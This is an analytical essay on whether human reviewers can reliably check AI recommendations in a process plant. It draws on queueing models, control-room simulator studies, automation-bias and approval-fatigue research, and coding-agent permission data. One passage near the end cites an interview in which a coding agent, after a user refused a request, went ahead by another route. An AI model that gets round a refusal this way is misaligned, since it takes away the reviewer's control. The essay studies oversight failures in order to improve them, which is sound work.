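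An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to Chemical Engineering, operators can handle ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and only if the alarms are simple. An AI recommendation that takes 8 minutes to check is far more demanding than a simple alarm.

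The 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the Milford Haven explosion averaged one every 2.4 seconds. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive alarms as one cause, along with several others. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. More reviewers would have helped with the number of alarms, but not much with the valve, unless one of them had gone outside to look at it or worked out its position from the flow.

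### Staffing for the worst quarter of an hour

Chemical companies in Britain have a method for deciding whether a control room has enough people, based on emergencies rather than averages. Brabazon and Conlin (2001) developed it in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* for HSE, which had noticed that chemical sites were cutting their operating teams. A site picks dangerous scenarios, including those with the worst consequences and the heaviest workload. For each scenario, assessors work through eight trees of yes/no questions to check whether staff could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time.

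One tree concerns an operator who leaves the control room. The assessors compare the longest absence with the shortest time in which a scenario becomes unrecoverable. If the absence is longer, they check how an alarm would reach the operator outside, whether that route has a backup, and whether both are reliable enough. An arrangement fails if it has no sound answer to these questions. The assessors then grade training, fatigue, teamwork and management on ladders from poor to best practice, with a line below which the arrangement is unacceptable.

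The method identifies a team that is too small but does not calculate the right size. A site that fails can add people, move tasks to someone else, rewrite procedures or improve the equipment. Brabazon and Conlin had reason not to specify a size. They describe simulator research at Halden in Norway and Loviisa in Finland that compared nuclear crews of different sizes in conventional and computerised control rooms. An extra crew member helped when operators had to piece together raw data from conventional panels, but made little difference when an advanced display had already combined it. However, the computerised control rooms increased workload, and did so more for small crews. A site would be rash to install an AI adviser and cut the team at the same time on the assumption that the AI reduces the work.

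Conlin and O'Meara (2004), in *Assessing Longford Gas Plant 1 Staffing Arrangements*, applied the method to a gas plant in Victoria, Australia, using evidence given to the public inquiry into an accident there. In September 1998, an explosion and fire at the plant killed two workers and cut off most of the state's natural gas for two weeks. One operator sat at the control panel and another worked outside. The panel operator received hundreds to thousands of alarms in a 12-hour shift. On the morning of the accident, he also helped to test alarms for a pumping station 80 kilometres away and to shut down an unrelated piece of plant. When he called for help with a heater that had tripped, the outside operator radioed that he would be back in ten minutes, which was too long.

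They judged that the plant partly met one of the method's six principles, continuous supervision by skilled operators, and fell short on the other five. They already knew the outcome, and Conlin had helped to design the method, so the case illustrates the method more than it tests whether the method predicts accidents. The ten minutes still matter when a company proposes a second reviewer who is "on call". If that person needs ten minutes to reach the screen, only ten remain for the review at the invented plant, and a check that nominally takes 8 minutes will often take longer than that.

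HSE's *Human factors* page lists the method as essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change, and the Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extends it to automated plant. Any change that could alter the result of the assessment counts as a staffing change, even if the number of people stays the same. Giving an operator six AI recommendations an hour to approve surely counts as one, so the company would assess the staffing arrangement before switching the AI on and again within six months.

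### Missed errors that come back as work

In the queue models so far, a recommendation is finished once someone has reviewed it. Bartolucci and Vivo also include the errors that reviewers miss, which return to the same people as repair work. These repairs add a few very long jobs to the queue. The factor (1 + c²)/2 grows with the spread of job lengths, so the wait can rise even while the average job gets shorter. They call this gap the variance wedge.

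In one example, a team takes about an hour to do each task by hand, with little variation. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but in 15% of cases the reviewer misses an error that causes hours of extra work later, which brings the average to 51 minutes per task. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, because the time per task varies more with AI. Once about three tasks arrive every four hours, the wait becomes shorter with AI. The manual team is then so close to overload that AI's lower average time outweighs the extra variation, so the model does not show that AI assistance is worse in general.

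The effect can be larger at the invented plant. Suppose a full check takes exactly 8 minutes and catches everything, a 4-minute check misses half of the wrong recommendations, and the reviewer later has to spend three uninterrupted hours repairing the result of each miss. If one recommendation in a hundred leads to a repair, the average work per recommendation falls from 8 minutes to 4 + 0.01 × 180 = 5.8 minutes. But the average wait rises from 16 minutes to 42, because everything that arrives during a repair has to wait for it to end. In practice the plant would probably give the repair to a maintenance crew, which would take the work out of the reviewer's queue.

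Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how much checking is worthwhile when the queue is long. Their reviewer takes a quick look at each item and forms an estimate π of the chance that it is wrong. A missed error costs K. A minute of the reviewer's time costs θ, which includes the delay to everything else in the queue. Checking for r minutes shrinks the remaining risk at a rate κ, so the total expected cost is

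θr + Kπe^(−κr)

A check is worth starting only if its first moments prevent more loss than they cause, which requires κKπ > θ. The reviewer should therefore pass without checking any item with π below θ/(κK). A longer queue raises θ and therefore raises this threshold. In one calculation, an increase in the share of risky items lengthens the queue and raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let more items through unchecked when more of them are wrong.

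Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a missed error does as much harm as losing 300 minutes of reviewer time when the queue is empty, and checking removes the remaining risk at a rate of 0.3 a minute. With an empty queue, further checking is worthwhile only while the remaining risk is above a threshold of 1/(0.3 × 300) = 1.1%. A typical recommendation, with a 2% chance of being wrong, gets a check of about 2 minutes. If congestion makes the reviewer's time twice as valuable, the threshold rises to 2.2% and the typical recommendation gets no check, even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor too trusting.

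If K is a hundred times larger, as it might be for an action that could injure someone, the threshold stays near 0.02% even with the congestion. This is a reason to review dangerous actions first when review time is scarce. But reviewers would need to recognise those actions at a glance, and a plausible but wrong recommendation is by definition hard to recognise.

Bartolucci and Vivo built a mathematical model, choosing the parameter values for illustration, and did not observe any reviewers. Their model has no deadline. In it, each extra minute of waiting makes the outcome worse, whereas at the invented plant a decision after 19 minutes may be as good as one after 5, and a decision after 21 is useless. A deadline would probably make the pressure to skip checks more abrupt, but someone would have to add one to the model to confirm this.

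### A software company whose reviewers fell behind

Software offers better data on what people do when AI output outgrows review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The researchers used the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect on output, they compared the change in each developer's monthly total after starting to use AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. For review, they could only describe company-wide trends.

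| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Load per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were about 310 after it. Human reviewers commented on about 39 of the 100 and about 65 of the 310. The number of pull requests with human comments therefore increased in rough proportion to the number of reviewers, and the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month. The typical reviewer's approvals without a comment doubled. It looks as if each person could do a fairly fixed amount of careful review, and the extra pull requests were reviewed less carefully or by a machine.

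Waiting times followed the same pattern. The slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and that figure then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, the same figure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still about 73 in 2026. The company had become faster by having work bypass its reviewers, and someone looking only at the overall average would have thought the bottleneck was gone.

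He and colleagues found no sign that code quality collapsed. Each developer undid about 1.4 times as many changes, but total output rose by more, so the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. After merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are coarse. The measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully.

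Other evidence from software is less clear-cut. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a formal human review, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers, nearly all of whom had some experience of AI review, and found no support for the idea that using it solves the problem of review volume.

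The arithmetic of load and capacity applies fully to a plant, and reviewers there plausibly also approve faster under load. The reassuring figures on reverted work apply poorly, because a software team can usually undo a bad change within hours and automated tests catch many errors that a reviewer misses, while nobody can undo a ruptured vessel. Overload would also show up sooner in a plant that requires approval within 20 minutes than in a software team whose code can wait three days for a reviewer. It would appear as expired recommendations or as approvals that took seconds.

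The company's volume also tripled in a little over a year, faster than most employers could train reviewers. Naito (2026) shows in *Flow-by-Flow* that if review work grows by a constant percentage each year while the number of reviewers stays fixed, a one-off increase in reviewers gives only temporary relief. At 30% growth, doubling the reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. After that, two reviewers sharing a queue at the invented plant would be back at a utilisation of 0.8, with an average wait of 14 minutes and 42% of decisions late. Naito's argument concerns places such as patent offices, where anyone may submit work, and excludes institutions that control their own caseload. A plant's owner normally has that control, because recommendations multiply only when the owner installs another model or extends an existing one to more equipment. The owner should calculate the reviewers' new utilisation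 before approving either change.

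## What control-room experiments show about operators with AI advice

The error rates used so far come from methods for people who diagnose a fault without AI advice. Researchers at Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin ran an experiment much closer to human review of AI recommendations. Volunteers operated a simulated chemical plant while something went wrong, and some of them had AI suggestions on the screen.

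*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which used a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 alarms. The 92 volunteers, whose average age was 25, were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral candidates and a few professors. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then spent 15 to 18 minutes on each of three faults. The researchers say the study would be better with actual control-room operators.

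They put 23 people in each of four groups. Groups 2 to 4 had alarm rationalisation, which here meant colouring the alarms by importance.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Red, orange or yellow | On paper | No |
| 3 | Red, orange or yellow | On screen | No |
| 4 | Red, orange or yellow | On screen | Yes |

Only the AI distinguishes group 4 from group 3, so that comparison gives the cleanest estimate of its effect.

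Every participant faced the three faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself fails, and the operator has to switch to a slow-starting backup and turn down a pump in the meantime. In the third, a cooling fault that nobody can repair from the control room threatens to overheat the reactor, and alarms flood the screen. The operator has to control the reactor's temperature until the 18th minute, while a colleague goes to fix the cooling.

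The AI combines two models. The first, built from the plant's physical equations, predicts ten minutes ahead and selects the actions with the best expected outcome, but it gives only ranges, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. The second, trained by trial and error, proposes an exact value, such as 5.6. The screen shows that value only if it falls within the first model's range. The participant clicks to acknowledge the suggestion and then makes the change by hand.

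### An earlier start

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared the times of 21 people with the AI and 21 without it. The figures are averages in seconds, counted from the start of the fault.

| Fault | What the clock measured | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First action | 276 | 107 |
| 1 | Last adjustment of the nitrogen flow | 339 | 259 |
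| 2 | First action | 267 | 63 |
| 2 | Switch to the backup | 361 | 155 |
| 3 | First action | 190 | 117 |
| 3 | Last action before the temperature spiked | 788 | 680 |

On the first two faults, the AI group acted about three minutes sooner, far more than chance would explain. None of the differences on the third fault was statistically significant. The last row shows how long participants kept the temperature under control, so a longer time is better, and the AI group did worse there, if anything.

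Subtracting the rows shows that on the second fault, almost all the time saved with AI came before participants first touched a control. From the first action to the switch, participants took 91 seconds with AI and 95 without it. On the first fault, participants with AI took longer from the first action to the last adjustment, at 152 seconds compared with 63 without it.

This makes sense because the AI detected faults before the alarms sounded and named the cause. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the earlier warning from the benefit of the diagnosis. The difference matters to a plant that requires human approval, because people may accept a ready-made diagnosis without checking it.

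Response times also varied more with the AI. On the first fault, the standard deviation of the time to first action was 46 seconds without AI and 131 seconds with it, presumably because some participants acted on the suggestion at once while others overlooked it or went to the procedures first.

### Faster, but seldom more accurate

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed data from 87 of the 92 participants. They measured accuracy as the squared difference between the value a participant set and the middle of the range in the written procedure. On the first fault, participants with AI were faster, but accuracy did not differ significantly. On the second, they were both faster and more accurate. On the third, neither speed nor accuracy differed significantly.

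The accuracy scores have two weaknesses. The target is the procedure's range, which does not change with the plant's state. The researchers also replaced six missing scores with 0, which is a perfect score on a scale of squared differences.

Avoiding a bad outcome matters more than coming close to the recommended value. The AI group had better outcomes on the second fault, measured on a scale from a safe state to a collapsed tank. But the error rate, meaning the share of participants who failed to recover the plant, did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 on any of the three faults.

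Amazu and colleagues also report that the AI group had better "overall performance" on the first two faults. This adds little to the comparison of recovery times, because they defined overall performance by recovery time and rated the fastest quarter of participants optimal. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's results over all three faults. They found higher overall performance without AI, although plant outcomes were nearly equal. The same experiment can therefore favor either group, depending on how the analyst combines the faults.

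Amazu and colleagues then tried to predict who would fail. The number of alarms and the choice of fault were the best predictors, though the number of alarms is partly a result of failure and so a poor guide to causes. The time to first action did not help predict failure in either of their two statistical models. That finding is harder to dismiss, at least for this simulator.

### The alarm flood

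Most people failed on the third fault, and the two models give conflicting results on whether the AI helped. The table shows each model's estimated chance of success.

| Group | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1: white alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| 2: coloured alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| 3: coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| 4: the same, with AI | 31% | 45% |

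The AI group ranks third in one column and first in the other. The logistic regression appears to treat the group number as a quantity, with a single coefficient for all four groups. If so, it assumes that each step from group 1 to group 4 shifts the odds by the same amount, and a steady improvement is partly a result of that assumption. The Bayesian network doesn't assume this, so its ranking is more believable, though a difference of 5 percentage points in a group of 21 is only about one person.

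The evidence for colouring the alarms is stronger. Group 2 failed significantly less often than group 1 on the third fault and kept the reactor under control for longer. The researchers ran about 30 tests for each pair of groups, so one or two would look significant by chance, but here two related measures both favour group 2. An owner with a limited budget might reasonably sort the alarms before buying an AI adviser.

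### What the participants understood

Reviewers can reject bad advice only if they know what the plant is doing. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured it in two ways. Participants rated their own awareness after each fault, and the ratings did not differ significantly between those with AI and those without. Observers also asked participants questions during the fault and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The AI group scored clearly worse on these questions, which the team attributed to over-reliance on the AI.

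That explanation is plausible, but the comparison wasn't quite fair. The observers asked the AI group different questions, some of them about the suggestion itself. They also asked the first question as early as the second minute, compared with around the sixth for many of the others, which left less time to work out what was happening. The abstract by Abbas and colleagues reports that situation awareness increased, but their comparison of the groups shows lower scores with AI on both measures.

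The workload results are also weaker than the summaries suggest. On a standard six-part questionnaire, only frustration was clearly lower with AI, and the overall score did not differ. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) measured pupil size in 41 participants. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and they were 5% to 9% smaller in the AI group. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly.

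Smaller pupils could mean that the AI left people with attention to spare, but Abbas and colleagues raise the possibility that people found the task less engaging. Spare attention lets a reviewer check more, while a reviewer who has lost interest will check less, and pupil size alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Advice that was nearly always right

The biggest gap in these experiments is that they tested operators only with good advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested values as optimal, and none of the four groups received deliberately wrong suggestions or lost the AI halfway through a fault. The results therefore show what happens when people follow sound advice, but not how often they miss bad advice.

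On two of the faults, the AI's first suggestion wasn't the solution. On the second, its initial diagnosis was the control valve. Ten seconds later, the nitrogen flow still did not match the expected value, and the AI correctly changed its diagnosis to the main supply. A participant who spent those ten seconds reading would have seen the correction.

On the third fault, the AI first recommended setting the cooling flow by hand, which didn't work, and then recommended calling the supervisor. The AI's advantage disappeared on this fault. The alarm flood began in the same scenario, so the experiment doesn't show whether the failed advice or the alarms were responsible.

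Abbas and colleagues found that participants who departed further from the AI's values took longer to recover and tended to have worse outcomes. The researchers measure performance by how closely participants followed the AI's values, which is reasonable when the AI is right. At the invented plant, a reviewer with a perfect score on that measure would approve every wrong recommendation.

Eye-tracking showed that the AI group looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. One participant followed only the AI, but another relied on the procedures, and a third checked one against the other. Participants who thought it important to validate the AI opened more of the plant's displays. This takes time, but it is closer to how an owner would want a reviewer to behave.

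*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports several problems that observers saw but that are not visible in the averages. Several participants did not notice the AI's suggestion immediately, and some skipped crucial steps while following it. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. When the AI and the procedures seemed to conflict, participants stopped using the AI, even though the two often just presented the same task differently. Rejecting advice on this basis offers little protection, because a person who drops sound advice over a difference in wording may also accept bad advice that is worded like the procedure.

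They recommend hiding the AI's suggestion at first and letting operators ask for it when their own judgement is not enough. This would probably keep operators more engaged with the plant, but they would also lose much of the earlier start, which was the AI's main measured benefit. Mietkiewicz and colleagues instead suggest using the AI when there is too little time for the normal procedures, but that is also when operators are least able to check its advice.

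### Nuclear power, railways and air traffic

In 2012, Hsieh and colleagues tested a tool that helps nuclear operators find the right procedure for an abnormal event. The participants were 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators, and they had to pass a qualification test first. According to a summary by Abbas and colleagues, participants made 25% fewer errors and took 25% less time to decide when they used the tool. It is easier to help operators choose from a known list of procedures than to help them judge an open-ended recommendation. The tool also followed fixed rules, so its errors would be more predictable than those of a model that learns from data.

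Research on driverless trains offers a better way to separate good advice from bad. In one experiment in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 participants evaluated an AI meant to detect people. Each participant saw the AI perform perfectly in one condition, miss people in another, and both miss people and raise false alarms in a third. The participants came from a university's volunteer pool and were aged 18 to 68, so their results can't substitute for results from train drivers. But a plant could copy the design by giving its own reviewers a mix of sound and faulty recommendations and recording how long they took and what they approved.

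Air traffic researchers have concentrated on testing the AI itself. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) put AI agents through a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers, and expert instructors helped judge their performance. The instructors assessed how well the AI controlled traffic rather than deciding whether to follow its advice, so the method doesn't measure how often controllers miss bad advice.

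A certified test does measure the AI's error rate, which a plant also needs to know. The share of recommendations that are wrong but still approved is the AI's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' miss rate. If a certified test led the supplier to cut the invented plant's wrong recommendations from 2% to 1%, wrong approvals would halve even if the reviewers didn't change, provided the remaining errors were no harder to spot. They might be harder to spot, because testing tends to remove the obvious errors first.

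### What working plants record

Measurements from working plants mostly cover production and workload, such as the steam savings that Evonik and Yokogawa reported and the alarms that Reising and Montgomery counted. None of these figures is a miss rate, and little field evidence links review speed to incidents.

Plants already log the changes that operators make by hand, but Amazu and colleagues write that companies rarely analyse these logs and that little research has used them to predict errors. Companies also designed the logs for other purposes. When researchers examined data from one gas producer, they found it hard to extract useful measures of behaviour because of how the company had recorded the data.

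In the formaldehyde experiment, participants often forgot to click the button that acknowledged the AI's suggestion, so the clicks alone would be a poor record of who had read the advice. Researchers have also tried to infer workload from operators' speech, alarms and use of the controls at the Halden facility. Amazu and colleagues report that the best models were right 61% of the time for crews, and about 72% on average when trained on a single operator. Those figures seem too low for a manager to rely on the models to judge whether a particular reviewer was overloaded.

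Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether faster review is less safe. Suppose the invented plant's reviewer faces one dangerous recommendation a year and approves 10% of them, and that faster review would raise this to 20%. An owner would need about 230 years of plant operation under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 plants in each group, that would take about four and a half years. If the owner counted accidents instead, and only one dangerous approval in ten led to an accident, it would take about 45 years.

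Few owners could run such a comparison anyway. A company that installs an AI adviser often changes the screens, training and staffing at the same time, and has no identical, unchanged plant to serve as a control. Comparing fast and slow reviews within one plant would also be biased. Reviewers hurry when queues grow during upsets, when accidents are more likely for other reasons, which would make fast review look more dangerous than it is. They also finish easy cases quickly, which would make it look safer. These biases work in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

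Data from working plants are also private. The Turin and Dublin team published its simulator records, but plant owners have commercial and legal reasons to withhold their logs, which can show how a plant runs its process and, after an accident, who approved what.

Counting wrong approvals instead of accidents would give an answer much sooner. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% takes about 200 wrong recommendations under each arrangement, which the invented plant's AI produces in roughly ten weeks. But this requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and the log records a missed error as an ordinary approval.

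## How approval becomes automatic, and how to test for it

A manager who can't identify missed errors from the log may look at the approval rate instead. Over several weeks, the rate would reveal a reviewer who approves everything, but it wouldn't show whether a reviewer refuses the right recommendations. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98 in 100, one who catches half the errors and refuses nothing else approves 99, and one who never refuses approves all 100. But a reviewer who approves both wrong recommendations and refuses two sound ones also approves 98.

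A high approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for its user and asks permission before some actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so careful users could also approve that many. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request was for permission to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

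Anthropic published the result to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own work at risk, so ordinary users may do better. Even so, unlike the 97% figure, the experiment measures what people do when they should refuse a request.

### Following the advice, or starting from it

Automation bias is easiest to measure when the same people judge the same cases with and without advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In about 7% of the assisted judgements, the AI was wrong and so was an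 expert who had been right without its estimate.

That 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right, so the experts followed more than 7% of the AI's wrong estimates. But the experts never repeated the task without AI, and people often judge the same image differently the second time, which may account for some of the changes. The AI also improved overall accuracy. Earlier medical studies found similar rates of 6% to 11%, and a meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that faulty advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

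Anchoring is a partial version of the same thing, in which a number seen early shifts a person's answer without replacing it. Rosbach and colleagues describe the final answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI's estimate

A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that they copied it. Average reliance, measured on the same scale, was 0.48 when there was no time limit. At that weight, an expert who would have answered 20% alone but sees an AI estimate of 40% answers about 30%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

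The weight of 0.48 shows how much a wrong number can move an expert, but it doesn't prove bias, because giving advice about half the weight is reasonable if the adviser is independent and roughly as good as oneself. A plant reviewer can often only accept or refuse a recommendation. An anchored reviewer would probably still refuse absurd recommendations but accept moderately wrong ones.

### Errors too rare to find

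People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

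Some targets were much rarer in a baggage-screening game, where 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

The invented plant's 2% combines every kind of error, so individual kinds may be too rare to fall on the safe side of that divide, even though the total appears to. Suppose there are 20 equally common kinds, such as a drifted sensor, outdated data on the raw material, or a maintenance crew that the AI doesn't know about. Each kind then occurs in 0.1% of recommendations, or about once a week across the whole plant. An individual reviewer might encounter each kind once a month.

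The percentages from these experiments don't transfer directly to plant review. Searching a picture takes a few seconds, while a plant reviewer has minutes and can look up records. Part of the laboratory effect may come from pressing the wrong key out of habit rather than failing to see the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how people who almost always press "absent" begin to press it too quickly. If plant reviewers develop the same habit with "approve", a short period in which they can withdraw an approval would let them correct some of those mistakes, with little downside when the deadline is 20 minutes away.

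### A machine that is usually right

Reviewers may also stop looking for errors, which psychologists call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on it and found that it occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An operator who handles alarms and AI recommendations at the same time is in that position.

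A recent experiment with a coding agent shows how people can check inadequately even when they are trying to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that an automatic check caught, and one with a silent defect that the check missed. The researchers told participants in advance that the check covered only basic functions.

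Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each check got.

| Stage reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| All usable cases | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
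| That check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Participant fixed the defect, including two found by other means | 28 |

Few people skipped checking. The largest loss came from checking the wrong thing, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its own code was correct. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A plant reviewer who confirms that a proposed steam setting is within its normal range has also checked the wrong thing if the problem is that someone is working on the line.

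Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that a plant should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the process rather than their familiarity with the tool.

The experiment also suggests that vigilance may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. This is weak evidence, because only six people contributed to the second figure. But at the invented plant, an average of 49 sound recommendations come between wrong ones, so vigilance has far longer to fade.

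These were low-stakes exercises, and several participants said they would check more carefully if the outcome mattered. The results also depended heavily on the defect, with participants fixing 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in another task.

### Too many requests

Unlike complacency, fatigue builds up with the number of decisions, whatever the reviewer thinks of the AI. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In its experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

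The invented plant's reviewer handles 48 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. That is close to Anthropic's 50, but the reviewer has minutes for each one, while a programmer may spend seconds. The two cases would be more alike if the plant also used the AI for many small adjustments.

Uninformative requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving AI agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request displayed a command without its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they don't measure how often review worked. Requests in a plant can also omit the effect of a change. A screen that proposes a new setpoint for a flow controller is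 less informative than one that also shows the expected pressure in the vessel.

Even people who review carefully can approve some actions automatically. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents and approve more actions. Whatever the reason, warning reviewers about past accidents may not be enough to prevent automatic approval.

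Fatigue can lead to automatic refusal as well as automatic approval. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a figure of 4,484 alerts a day for the average computer-security team, which considers 83% of them false alarms. Analysts learn to ignore the types of alert that are usually false. A plant whose AI often recommends unnecessary work could similarly end up with reviewers who refuse by habit, and their high override rate would look like careful review.

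### Deadlines, and who pays for delay

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of their images. Under the limit, the experts' reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They did not replace correct answers with the AI's wrong ones more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. For a plant, that would mean about the same number of wrong approvals but with larger consequences.

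Some other experiments found that people rely more on automation when time is short, but at least one found that they rely on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes a study in which participants were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time, possibly because they used the time to consider the AI's answer instead of looking for other evidence. *Offloading Score* (2026), by contrast, treats it as well established that time pressure increases reliance. It tested a new measure of reliance by giving people either one hour or four to build a web application and checking whether the measure was higher for the one-hour group.

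In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. Higher stakes made participants take longer, but if anything they tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong. An owner therefore can't assume that a longer review or a reminder of the danger will lower the miss rate.

Some of the pressure to approve without checking comes from how a company treats its reviewers. Suppose that at the invented plant the shift manager calls about every late decision, but the company traces only one wrong approval in ten back to the reviewer. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, each unchecked approval has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong and traced back. A reviewer who never checked anything would be caught about once every ten shifts, while a careful reviewer working alone would be late on most decisions.

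Evidence for this mechanism comes more from people's accounts than from experiments. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than growing trust. Refusing can also achieve little. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a plant's AI follows a refusal with a slightly different recommendation ten minutes later, the operator can clear the screen fastest by approving the first one.

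### Testing with seeded errors

All of these mechanisms can leave the same record of prompt approvals, so the plant has to test for misses directly. It can do this with seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong and places in the review stream to see whether the reviewer rejects them. Airport security has long used a similar test called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training.

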